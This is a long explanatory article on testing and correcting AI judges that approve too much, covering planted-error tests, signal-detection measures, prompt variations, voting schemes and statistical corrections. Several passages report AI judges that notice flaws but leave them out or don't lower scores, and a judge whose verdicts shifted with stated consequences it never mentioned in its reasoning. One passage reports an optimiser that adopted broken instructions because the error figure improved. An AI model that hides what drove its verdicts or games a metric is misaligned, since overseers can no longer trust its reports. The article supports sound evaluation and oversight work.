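In a later experiment, Nguyen and Bagci had an AI writer revise 24 drafts containing planted errors, with and without software that recalculated the numbers. Without the software, about three errors remained in each draft, and a fresh AI reviewer gave these drafts an average score of 27.0. With the software running automatically, no errors remained, and the average scores were between 26.9 and 27.5. So a writer revising only to raise the score would have had almost no reason to correct the numbers.

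### Missing a flaw and failing to penalise it

An AI reviewer may therefore give a damaged paper a high score because it missed the flaw, as Alharbi's models usually did, or because it noticed the flaw but didn't lower the score. The tester can't tell which happened from the score alone and has to read the comments as well.

The example reviewer approves 75 of every 100 weak proposals. Suppose the tester reads its comments on those 75 and finds that 45 point out the flaw. The reviewer then missed the flaw in 30 proposals and approved the other 45 despite identifying it. Applicants who read their comments would learn about the flaw in those 45 cases, but an official who sees only the verdicts would not learn about any of the 75.

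The tester should count a flaw as seen only if the comments treat it as a flaw. Repeating a wrong number isn't enough, so the quotation rates for the Claude models don't show how often each failure occurred. Alharbi's stricter rule, which required the review to say what was wrong, would be better.

Other studies have found clearer cases of the second failure. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' study, the judges sometimes described a planted error correctly but left the score unchanged. Nguyen and Bagci cite research in which AI reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still recommended acceptance.

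An AI reviewer can also notice a flaw and leave it out of its report. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several reviewing systems on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system listed the error as a weakness in only 27% of them. Some of the errors it failed to report were in its working notes, so a tester who read only the final review would conclude that the system had missed them.

### Telling accepted papers from rejected ones

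Planted errors test only one part of reviewing, so testers also compare accepted conference papers with rejected ones. Teo and colleagues did this with 303 submissions to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, about half of them accepted. They compared their own system with the same three earlier systems, LLM-Review, AgentReview and the AI Reviewer.

LLM-Review doesn't give scores, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 predict a score from the text of every review, without any numerical ratings. For human reviews, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 to 0.78, so a score predicted from the wording usually reflects how much the reviewer liked the paper.

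For LLM-Review and AgentReview, the average predicted scores of accepted and rejected papers were almost identical. For the other two systems, accepted papers had clearly higher averages at all three conferences. Even the wording of the LLM-Review and AgentReview reviews didn't reveal which papers were better, whereas the Claude reviews often contained information that the score left out.

The two failures may have simple causes. LLM-Review cuts off long papers, so it may never have read the parts that mattered. AgentReview's instructions discourage scores of 7 or more before the authors have replied, and it mostly gave scores between 4 and 6. The test was also harder than it sounds, because ICML and NeurIPS publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, and authors are more likely to agree if the paper came close to acceptance.

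Finding errors and recognising good papers turned out to be partly separate abilities. The AI Reviewer caught only 6.5% of the planted contradictions, yet its predicted scores had correlations of 0.33 to 0.54 with human scores. Its scores were still informative, perhaps because it responds to things like the importance of the question or the number of experiments.

The number of comments a reviewer makes, rather than the score it gives, provides some of the best evidence against indiscriminate approval. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared highly regarded papers with poorly regarded ones, as measured by citations, awards and human scores. Reviewing each paper one passage at a time, GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on the weaker papers and 16 on the stronger ones. When one weak and one strong paper were paired at random, the weak one received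 more comments 83% of the time. In a separate test, the same set-up caught 71.6% of planted errors.

The 83% probably overstates the model's ability. Nguyen and colleagues chose papers from the two ends of the range, which are easier to tell apart than typical submissions. They also used papers from 2021 and 2022 so that citations had time to build up, so GPT-5.5 may already have known some of the famous ones. When they compared only award-winning or highlighted papers with rejected ones, the figure fell to 66%, and that comparison included so few papers that chance could explain the difference from 50%.

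## Finding out why a judge approves too much

A reviewer that approves 75 of 100 weak proposals may be unable to see their flaws, or something in its instructions may bias it towards approval. Asking it to explain its verdicts is unlikely to show which. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers added labels giving an answer's date or its type of author (an expert, an ordinary person or a language model). The labels shifted AI judges' verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned the labels in their written reasons.

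A more reliable method is to change one thing about the judge's task, submit the same 100 sound and 100 weak proposals again in fresh conversations, and count the verdicts that change. Running the original test twice shows how many verdicts change even when the task stays the same. The direction of the changes matters too. If 15 verdicts on weak proposals change, 12 to rejection and three to approval, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 28.

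The tester should also read some of the judge's raw replies, because the fault may be in the software that records them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that rewrote the instructions of an AI judge of code quality. One rewrite deleted the marking guide. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the judge's measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program adopted the broken instructions as an improvement.

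### Asking for faults before the verdict

The first change is to have the judge list any serious faults and their locations before giving its verdict. If the list leaves out the planted flaw, the judge probably can't detect it. If the list includes the flaw and the judge now rejects the proposal, it could already detect the flaw but wasn't using that ability. If it lists the flaw and still approves, it either needs more evidence before it will reject anything or doesn't consider this flaw serious. The Claude reviewers that quoted wrong numbers and barely lowered their scores may have had this problem.

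A direct request is necessary because judges don't report everything they notice. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had eight AI models write court rulings in cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The models adopted the error in only 2.9% of the rulings, but with ordinary instructions they named and corrected it in only 9%. When the instructions stated a duty to correct errors, the correction rate rose to 25%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 53% to 84%, while two other models' rates didn't change.

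Whether the judge gives its reasons before or after the score may also matter. Wahi's code judge scored 54 directories of software from 1 to 5. Four rounds of changes, including stricter definitions and caps on the scores for known defects, did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Putting the reasons before the score then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, the gain was only five directories, or three compared with the original instructions, and an AI model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

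Wahi also describes a failure that a list of faults would not fix. One software library contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive, mistaking a fault for a strength.

The main risk of asking a judge for faults is that it will invent some. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether each program met the requirements. When GPT-4o answered only yes or no on one set of 164 tasks, it accepted four faulty programs and rejected 43 correct ones. When it also had to explain and fix any program it rejected, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 120 of the 164 correct ones.

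Those instructions put the verdict first, so the explanation can't have informed it. The request for a fix may have been enough to make the model look for something to fix. Across all five models, the judge claimed that the program's logic was wrong in 48% of the wrongful rejections with explanations, often without giving a checkable example. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. The models are fairly old, and their results varied a lot. When required to explain their verdicts, Gemini 2.0 Flash became only moderately stricter, and Mistral Small became more lenient on one set of tasks.

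General warnings can have a similar drawback. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges an incomplete record to help them check whether documents were up to date, and the judges then missed faults they had caught from the text alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges caught most of those faults again, but their false alarms also returned.

The tester therefore has to compare verdicts on sound proposals too. Suppose that listing faults first cuts the example reviewer's approvals of weak proposals from 75 to 50. If its approvals of sound ones fall only from 96 to 92, its d' rises from 1.08 to about 1.41, so listing faults has helped it tell weak proposals from sound ones. If they fall to 86, d' is still 1.08 and listing faults has only made the reviewer stricter.

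### Reversing the question

Some judges may approve because they tend to say yes. A tester can check for this by asking "Is this proposal sound enough to fund?" in one conversation and "Is this proposal too flawed to fund?" in another. The shorter questions "Is it sound?" and "Is it flawed?" would not work, because yes is the correct answer to both when a sound proposal has a small flaw.

| "Sound enough to fund?" | "Too flawed to fund?" | What the answers suggest |
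|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The judge approves the proposal |
| No | Yes | The judge rejects the proposal |
| Yes | Yes | The judge tends to say yes |
| No | No | The judge tends to say no |

If most of the 75 weak proposals the reviewer approved get a yes and then a no, a habit of saying yes doesn't explain the approvals. If most get two yeses, the approvals depend on how the tester worded the question.

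Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, with 14 AI judges on four tasks. In one task, the judge decided whether a comment was toxic or, in the reversed version, non-toxic. Every judge contradicted itself sometimes, from 5.7% of cases for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The overall lean towards yes or no was much smaller. The Llama models leaned towards yes by up to 2.4 percentage points and OpenAI's models towards no by up to 1.4. Llama 3.2 1B had almost no lean, so it evidently said yes to both versions about as often as it said no to both. Because these contradictions can cancel out in the overall figure, the tester should count double yeses and double noes separately.

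The task also affected the models' answers. Judging grammar or toxicity pushed them about three points towards yes, while judging truthfulness or whether a response would help with something prohibited pushed them about three points towards no.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that language models were biased towards answering "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Braun had expected them to share the human tendency to agree. The experiment put questions about legal texts to five models in several wordings. The neutral wording offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void", while other wordings asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that a clause was valid. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

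Braun's own counts make the second half of that finding doubtful. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compares the number of noes with how often the model chose the second label in the neutral wording. But a model that says no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is choosing the first label. The pollsters' check of adding up the yeses to opposite questions, which should total 100%, works better here. In English, the yeses to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" total 98% for GPT-4o, but between 120% and 130% for the two Llama models, Mistral Small and Gemma 2. By this test, four of the five models tended to say yes, and the difference between Llama and GPT fits what Hwang and colleagues found.

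In Braun's counts, all five models endorsed the first label less often when it was presented as a claim than when they chose between two labels (the neutral wording). GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral wording and 1,249 times when asked a plain yes-or-no question. A judge asked "Is this sound?" might therefore be stricter than one asked "Is this sound or unsound?", so the neutral choice is worth adding as a third version of the test. Braun used only legal texts and only one wording for each version of a question.

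### Changing the worked examples

Instructions for AI judges often include a few worked examples, and people tend to pick examples of good work. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* shows how much this choice can matter. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They used the same 200 answers from each of two collections throughout and varied the four examples that the judge saw first.

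| Verdicts in the four examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| *For comparison: accepted by people* | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the examples were accepted ones, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rate, while an equal skew towards rejected examples barely changed it. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected seven when most examples were accepted ones, compared with 33 and 30 when most were rejected ones.

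The researchers suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so the acceptance-heavy examples added to that lean and the rejection-heavy ones only cancelled it. The table gives little support for this, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. The researchers could have tested the idea directly by recording how close the judge was to changing each verdict, but they did not. The result also comes from one judge and one set of examples skewed in each direction. The acceptance-heavy set contained a different mix of questions, though the researchers argue that this is unlikely to explain such a large jump.

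A tester can run the judge with no examples, with balanced ones and with mostly rejected ones. If approvals of weak work fall when the examples are balanced, the examples were part of the cause. If nothing changes, the tester can rule them out. Trying several sets of each type is worthwhile because, in the same study, the choice of a single example moved the measured accuracy by up to 18 points. Some of that movement occurred because the model writing the answers also saw the example.

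### Changing the stated consequences

The instructions may also mention what depends on the verdict. The city might tell its reviewer that rejected applicants can't apply again for a year. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether such information makes judges more lenient. Three AI judges labelled 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, first with no mention of consequences and then with a short note about them. The note took one of three forms. It said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The third form ought to make a careful judge stricter.

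All three notes made the judges slightly more lenient on average. The third had the largest effect, cutting the share of subtly harmful responses that DeepSeek-R1-32B called unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3% on one benchmark. That model's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences in any of 4,560 judgements, so reading it would not have revealed the cause.

The evidence is weaker than this sounds. On a second benchmark, the same note made the same judge slightly stricter, raising the share of subtly harmful responses it called unsafe from 34.9% to 37.2%. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across the two safety benchmarks, but their detailed results average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. On the first benchmark, the judges also called fewer harmless responses unsafe, which suggests that they became less willing to call any response unsafe rather than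 less able to recognise harm.

The experiment also had no neutral note for comparison. Any sentence headed "important context" might have had some effect, even if it didn't mention consequences. A tester should therefore compare three versions of the instructions: the original, one with the consequences removed, and one with the consequences replaced by a neutral sentence of the same length, such as the application deadline. If the second and third versions both reduce approvals of weak proposals, the consequences were probably making the reviewer lenient.

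### Rubrics that an empty answer passes

Sometimes a judge approves too much because it is following faulty instructions. Suppose the city's rubric tells the reviewer to reject a proposal if it contains a false statement, an unrealistic budget or an impossible timetable. The proposal "Attendance unfolds through the quiet geometry of care" contains none of these. A reviewer could note that it describes no study and still approve it, because the rubric lists only what a proposal must not contain. A proposal about fluoride varnish would also pass, as long as its budget and timetable were realistic.

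To find gaps in the rubric, the tester submits empty, generic and off-topic decoys and reads the judge's comments as well as its verdicts. If the comments mention the problem but the verdict is still "approve", the rubric is the most likely cause. The tester then adds a requirement that proposals state a question, a method and a way of measuring the result, and runs the same items again. If the empty proposals now fail and the sound ones still pass, the judge could already tell them apart. If the empty ones still pass, changing the rubric further is unlikely to help.

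Judges often overlook missing content, even when the rubric asks for that content. In Sun and colleagues' test with computer-using agents, accepting an incomplete task made up two thirds of the judges' errors and was every judge's most common error. Sun and colleagues suggest telling judges to verify completion explicitly, but did not test whether this works.

### Judges that are too harsh

AI judges can also be too strict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared AI and human scores on seven datasets that people had rated on multi-level scales. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev (a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer) all gave lower average scores than people did on six of the seven. The gap was largest for essays by English learners. People gave these essays a 4 or 5 in 36% of cases, while none of these models did so in more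 than 4.2%.

The harsh scores may be the fault of the instructions, not the models. The judges read rewritten versions of the marking guides, without examples, while the human raters had the original instructions and may have learned conventions that the rewritten guides left out. The researchers also rounded up almost half of the human scores for the essays, which fell exactly between two levels. Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, gave lower scores than people did in only four of the seven collections in its main set-up, so the same guides don't always lead to harsh scores.

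Long accounts of how someone checked their work can make judges harsher too. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment, the worst-affected judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations when it saw no such account and 96% when it saw the most detailed one. Its confidence didn't help identify these errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. After Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, about half of the remaining wrongful rejections across the five judges cited a requirement that no review positively confirmed, which the judges treated as unmet.

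Judges that check the work of AI agents can be easier to push towards rejection than towards approval. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added a statement that the agent had done badly or well, and counted how often this turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On a set of database tasks, negative statements overturned 61% of the correct verdicts they contradicted, and positive ones overturned 34%. Negative statements also had more effect on three of the other four sets. On the remaining set, which contained programming tasks where most attempts had succeeded, positive statements overturned 36% and negative ones 21%.

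This is roughly the opposite of what happened with the skewed examples, where only the push towards acceptance worked. The experiments differed in their models and tasks, and in whether the judge was given examples of earlier work or a claim about the work under review. Neither result shows that AI judges in general are easier to push in one direction.

### Which conditions go with leniency or severity

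When a judge grades answers already known to be right or wrong, with no pressure either way, it often makes more wrongful acceptances than wrongful rejections, as Zhu's judge did. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrongful acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges, although that share depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong. These judges also rejected some correct mathematical solutions that used unusual notation or methods, so original work may be more likely to be wrongly rejected than ordinary work.

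A judge seems most likely to be lenient when the work is missing something, when most of the worked examples are approvals, or when the work comes with a plausible explanation that the judge can't easily check, as Cai and colleagues found. Stated consequences may make it slightly more lenient. A judge seems most likely to be severe when the instructions ask for faults and fixes, when someone says that the work is bad, or when it tries to confirm every requirement from unclear evidence. But the model matters as much as these conditions, as the differences between Chen and colleagues' judges show, and most of these studies tested only a few models, often old ones.

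Several of these findings might be explained by what the judge does when it can't tell whether a requirement has been met. A judge told to "reject if you find a serious fault" would approve the doubtful cases, while one told to "approve only if you can confirm every requirement" would reject them. No study here tested this explanation across different tasks. A tester can check it for one judge by having it assess the same sound and weak proposals under both rubrics. If the second rubric mainly makes it reject more weak proposals, the judge can tell which ones are doubtful and was approving them anyway. If it rejects additional sound ones just as often, the rubric has only made the judge stricter overall.

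## Correcting for a judge that approves too much

A tester who knows how often a judge approves good and bad work can sometimes get useful information from the judge without improving it. For example, if a city wants to know what share of this year's proposals is sound, a simple formula can estimate that from a lenient reviewer's approvals. The formula can't help the city decide whether to fund a particular proposal, because it doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

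### Estimating how much of a batch is good

The example reviewer would approve 75% of proposals if all of them were weak and 96% if all of them were sound. Its actual approval rate of 92% is 17 points above the bottom of this 21-point range, so about 17/21 of the proposals, or 81%, are sound, which matches the experts' figure.

Lee and colleagues, who presented this correction at the 2026 ICML conference, derive it from the two ways an item can win approval: it is good and the judge recognises this, or it is bad and the judge misses the problem. If *g* is the share of good items, then

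approval rate = *g* × true positive rate + (1 − *g*) × (1 − true negative rate).

Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (approval rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J statistic. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Wrongful approvals raise the raw approval rate and wrongful rejections lower it, so the rate can be too high or too low. For the example reviewer, the two errors cancel out when about 95% of proposals are sound. The approval rate overstates the share of sound proposals when the true share is below that level and understates it when the true share is above.

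The tester can measure the two rates on a set that is half sound and half weak, even though the real batch is 81% sound. The formula requires only that the judge approves sound items at the same rate in both sets, and likewise for weak items. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections give biased estimates when the two sets differ in their share of sound items.

### How precise the estimate is

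Based on the test with 100 decoys, the reviewer's true negative rate could be anywhere from 18% to 34%. The formula puts the share of sound proposals at 71% if the rate is 18%, and at 87% if it is 34%.

Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the true positive rate as exact. If the reviewer really approves 92% of sound proposals instead of 96%, the formula says that every proposal is sound. Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of uncertainty in one variance:

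variance of *g* = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)² × *N*(1 − *N*)/*m*₀ + *g*² × *P*(1 − *P*)/*m*₁] / J².

Here *p* is the approval rate among *n* real items, *N* is the true negative rate measured on *m*₀ bad items, and *P* is the true positive rate measured on *m*₁ good ones. With 10,000 real proposals and 100 test items of each kind, the full method, which adds small-sample adjustments, gives a 95% interval from about 66% to 100%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the true positive rate, since most proposals are sound. Adding sound items to the test, as well as decoys, would therefore give a better estimate of the batch.

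The division by J² increases the error most. When J is 0.21, any error in the measured rates becomes almost five times as large in the final estimate.

Experts could get a better estimate without the AI reviewer by reading 200 of the real proposals, chosen at random. Their estimate would be 81%, plus or minus about five points. Checking 200 test items takes at least as much expert time and gives a much wider interval. The city can reuse the test items for later batches if the judge's behaviour stays the same, but any error in the measured rates will then affect every batch.

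Lee and colleagues work out when the AI judge is worth using for this purpose, assuming unlimited AI verdicts and a large but fixed number of human labels. If the judge's two rates are equal, both must be at least about 85%. At 90% each, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone when between 17% and 83% of the items are good. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is worth using depends on the task as well as the judge.

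### When the correction fails

The formula sometimes gives impossible answers. If the example reviewer approved 97% of a batch, the formula would put the share of sound proposals at 105%. A small excess can be chance, but a large one means that the measured rates don't apply to that batch. Researchers often replace an impossible answer with the nearest possible one. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero when estimating how often different reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Replacing impossible answers can hide evidence that the measured rates are wrong.

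The formula divides by J, so it fails when J is zero and gives a nearly worthless answer when J is just above zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used an AI judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

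Correcting both models' results with a single shared pair of rates made the error worse. Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but widened the interval to between 64 points behind and 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge less weight when its J is low. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

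The city could make the same mistake when comparing two years of proposals. If applicants have started using AI to write more polished proposals, the reviewer may approve more weak ones than before, and correcting with last year's rates would make this year's batch look better than it is. Fiedler recommends publishing both rates and J, with their intervals, and making a weaker claim when they look bad instead of searching for a formula that gives a better result.

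The formula also can't correct for a judge that never rejects anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI assistant that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a 100% approval rate, the formula's estimate of the share of good conversations is at least 100%, whatever the measured rates.

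The correction also goes wrong if the decoys are easier to reject than the weak proposals the judge receives in practice. If the example reviewer rejected 40% of the decoys instead of 25%, the formula would estimate the share of sound proposals at 89% instead of 81%.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that decoys written by AI may be too easy. Four AI judges marked 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers to the same problems by language models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro's mark was at least two points from the expert's for 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the imitations. The other three judges showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Two people who marked 50 of the students' answers never differed by two points or more. The two sets of answers may have differed in quality as well as authorship, and the figures count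 harsh marks as well as lenient ones. Even so, the results are another reason to use real rejected work as decoys.

### Fourteen judges and a veto

Jain and colleagues, whose results inspired the example reviewer's rates, tested several ways of combining judges. Fourteen AI models each wrote feedback to help high-school students fix their 366 faulty Python programs, and the same models then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. People also labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

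Most of the judges had true positive rates above 96% and true negative rates below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but approved the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Its J of 0.37 is well above the example reviewer's 0.21, but its d' of 1.07 is almost the same as the example reviewer's 1.08, so it may be stricter without being any better at telling valid feedback from invalid. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, Gemini would catch about 21 more invalid ones than the example reviewer but reject about 113 more valid ones.

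Jain and colleagues used AI judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The judges usually overestimated this share, but the largest error by any single judge was an underestimate of 17.6 points. That error was for Qwen Coder Plus, where people rated 92.8% of the feedback valid and the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

Majority voting, which required eight of the 14 judges to call the feedback valid, reduced the largest error to 14.8 points. Almost 10% of the individual verdicts were missing or unreadable, which made it harder for valid feedback to reach eight votes. After the researchers recovered most of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. Guessing 91% for every model would have done slightly better, with an error of at most 4.5 points, because the true shares for the six models all lay between 86.5% and 95.4%.

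The researchers then tried a veto, in which four "invalid" votes out of 14 were enough to reject a piece of feedback. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points and hardly depended on recovering the missing verdicts. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate) but rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate), compared with 19.2% for majority voting.

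The estimate for the batch can still be accurate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, the veto would wrongly approve about 52 invalid ones and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones, so the approval rate would be only one point too high. The veto would be much less useful to a teacher who relied on it to remove bad feedback, because only 23 of the roughly 65 pieces it rejected would be invalid.

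The best estimates came from regression, which extends the correction formula to many judges at once. Each judge's approval rate for each model's feedback depends on the share of that feedback that is valid and on the judge's two rates, all of which are unknown. With 14 judges and 14 models, there are 196 approval rates and only 42 unknowns. The regression finds the values that best reproduce the approval rates while staying close to the human labels.

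Without any human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, it did about as well as the veto. With labels for five models, only one labelled model at a time was left for testing, and the average error was 1.2 points. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average, so the regression roughly halved the error. It needed labels for about 5,000 pieces of feedback, and it assumes that a judge's rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback. It also doesn't identify which pieces are invalid.

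Voting can't solve that problem if the judges miss the same flaws. About a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, even after the missing verdicts had been recovered, so no voting rule could have rejected it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often judges share errors when they choose the better of two answers. It used ten judges, made from five small open models with two sets of instructions each, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Under the same formula as for reworded decoys, the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 0.21 × 9) ≈ 3.5 independent ones.

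Stronger judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Individually they chose the right answer 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding judges from other companies therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

### What it costs to catch more weak items

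To make better decisions about single proposals, the city has to reject more weak ones, and most ways of doing this also reject some sound ones. The simplest way is to set a stricter threshold. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 proposals if the example reviewer became stricter without getting better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. It uses the equal-width curves from signal detection theory, so the last two rows are approximate.

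| Share of weak proposals rejected | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | All rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (now) | 475 | 324 | 799 |
| 50% | 950 | 1,140 | 2,090 |
| 90% | 1,710 | 4,710 | 6,420 |

Going from 25% to 50% means rejecting about 1.7 more sound proposals for each additional weak one caught, and going from 50% to 90% means rejecting about 4.7 more. The first step may be worthwhile if funding a bad project does much more harm than turning away a good one. A stricter prompt usually involves the same trade-off. With one, Qwen2.5-32B stopped reporting differences between equal answers but also missed more real differences.

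Asking the judge to verify specific things can help it find flaws, as it did for Alharbi's reviewers, but the wording matters. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, corrected notes of medical consultations against the transcripts, then made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. The AI judges they tested were fairly good at noticing added or altered facts but close to chance at noticing missing ones. New wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation changed how readily the judges reported flaws but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions.

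Listing the facts from the consultation and checking the note for each one helped. A system that did this in several steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt using the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Both have a d' of about 1.2, so the single prompt may catch more omissions mainly because it flags notes more readily. Neither is good enough to rely on alone. Thresholds set on the planted omissions also did not carry over to notes written by commercial AI products.

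For proposals, the equivalent is a list of things that every proposal must contain, such as a comparison group and a way to measure the result. The number of sound proposals wrongly rejected depends on what is on the list. For example, requiring a comparison group would rule out a good proposal to count how many patients miss appointments.

Side-by-side comparison can help even when the city wants a score for each proposal. *MENLO* (2025), which covers chatbot responses in 47 languages, found that models scored responses more accurately when they saw two at once. Their success at identifying the better response rose by up to 18 percentage points. The city could place each new proposal next to one that experts consider just good enough to fund, and ask the reviewer to score both. If the city instead paired new proposals with each other and rejected the loser of each pair, it would reject half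 of them even when all were sound.

A mechanical check can catch some errors while losing almost no good work. Software can add up a budget or calculate whether a study has enough patients. If a proposal fails, the city can return it for correction instead of rejecting it. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, let AI judges check facts on the web before choosing the more accurate of two long answers. This raised a simple GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 63% to 81%. But more detailed instructions alone raised it to 78%, and adding web checks to those instructions gained only two more points.

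Mechanical checks also miss errors of reasoning. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule or formula, in solutions to engineering problems without changing any numbers. The paper reports that its automatic checks caught none, and that its four AI judges caught at most about a third. Software could confirm that the dental study's budget adds up and still miss that the patients are choosing their own groups.

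Human review takes the most time, but it can protect sound proposals directly. At its present threshold, the example reviewer rejects 799 of 10,000 proposals, and 324 of those are sound. If experts reread every rejection and always judged correctly, the city would stop 475 weak proposals without losing any sound ones. With the stricter threshold in the second row, they would reread 2,090 proposals and stop 950 weak ones. The city can make the reviewer stricter without harming applicants if it can pay for the rereading.

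Experts who reread only the rejected proposals will miss the weak ones that were approved. About 15% of the proposals that the example reviewer approves are weak, compared with 19% of all proposals, so its approval is hardly a reason to skip human review. Experts should also read a random sample of the approved proposals to estimate how much weak work is still getting through. If possible, more than one person should read each sampled proposal. When two people independently checked 80 of the coffee brand's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with only eight in common.

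### When to replace the judge

Before replacing a judge, the tester should check whether its complaints affect the result. In 220 conversations with the coffee assistant, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all of them. The gate depended only on technical failures and a few fixed checks, not on the judge's assessment of quality, so a new judge would not have changed the outcome. Zhang and colleagues suggest connecting the judge's assessment to the gate and adding the missing categories to the judge's rubric.

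If the judge's complaints do affect its decision and J could plausibly be zero, its approval may carry no information, and the city should stop using it. When J is clearly above zero but d' is low, a stricter threshold reduces wrongful approvals only by adding wrongful rejections. The judge then needs better information, such as a checklist or the results of a mechanical check. If d' stays low after that, the city should try another judge or leave the decision to people. When d' is high and the judge is merely lenient, changing the threshold is easier than replacing the judge.

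The example reviewer's J is low but clearly above zero. The reviewer could still help choose which proposals experts read first, since 59% of those it rejects are weak, but it should not approve proposals on its own. A replacement should do better on the same sound and weak items, and then on new ones, because the best of several candidates on one test may have been partly lucky. It also needs to catch flaws the old judge missed, since strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes.
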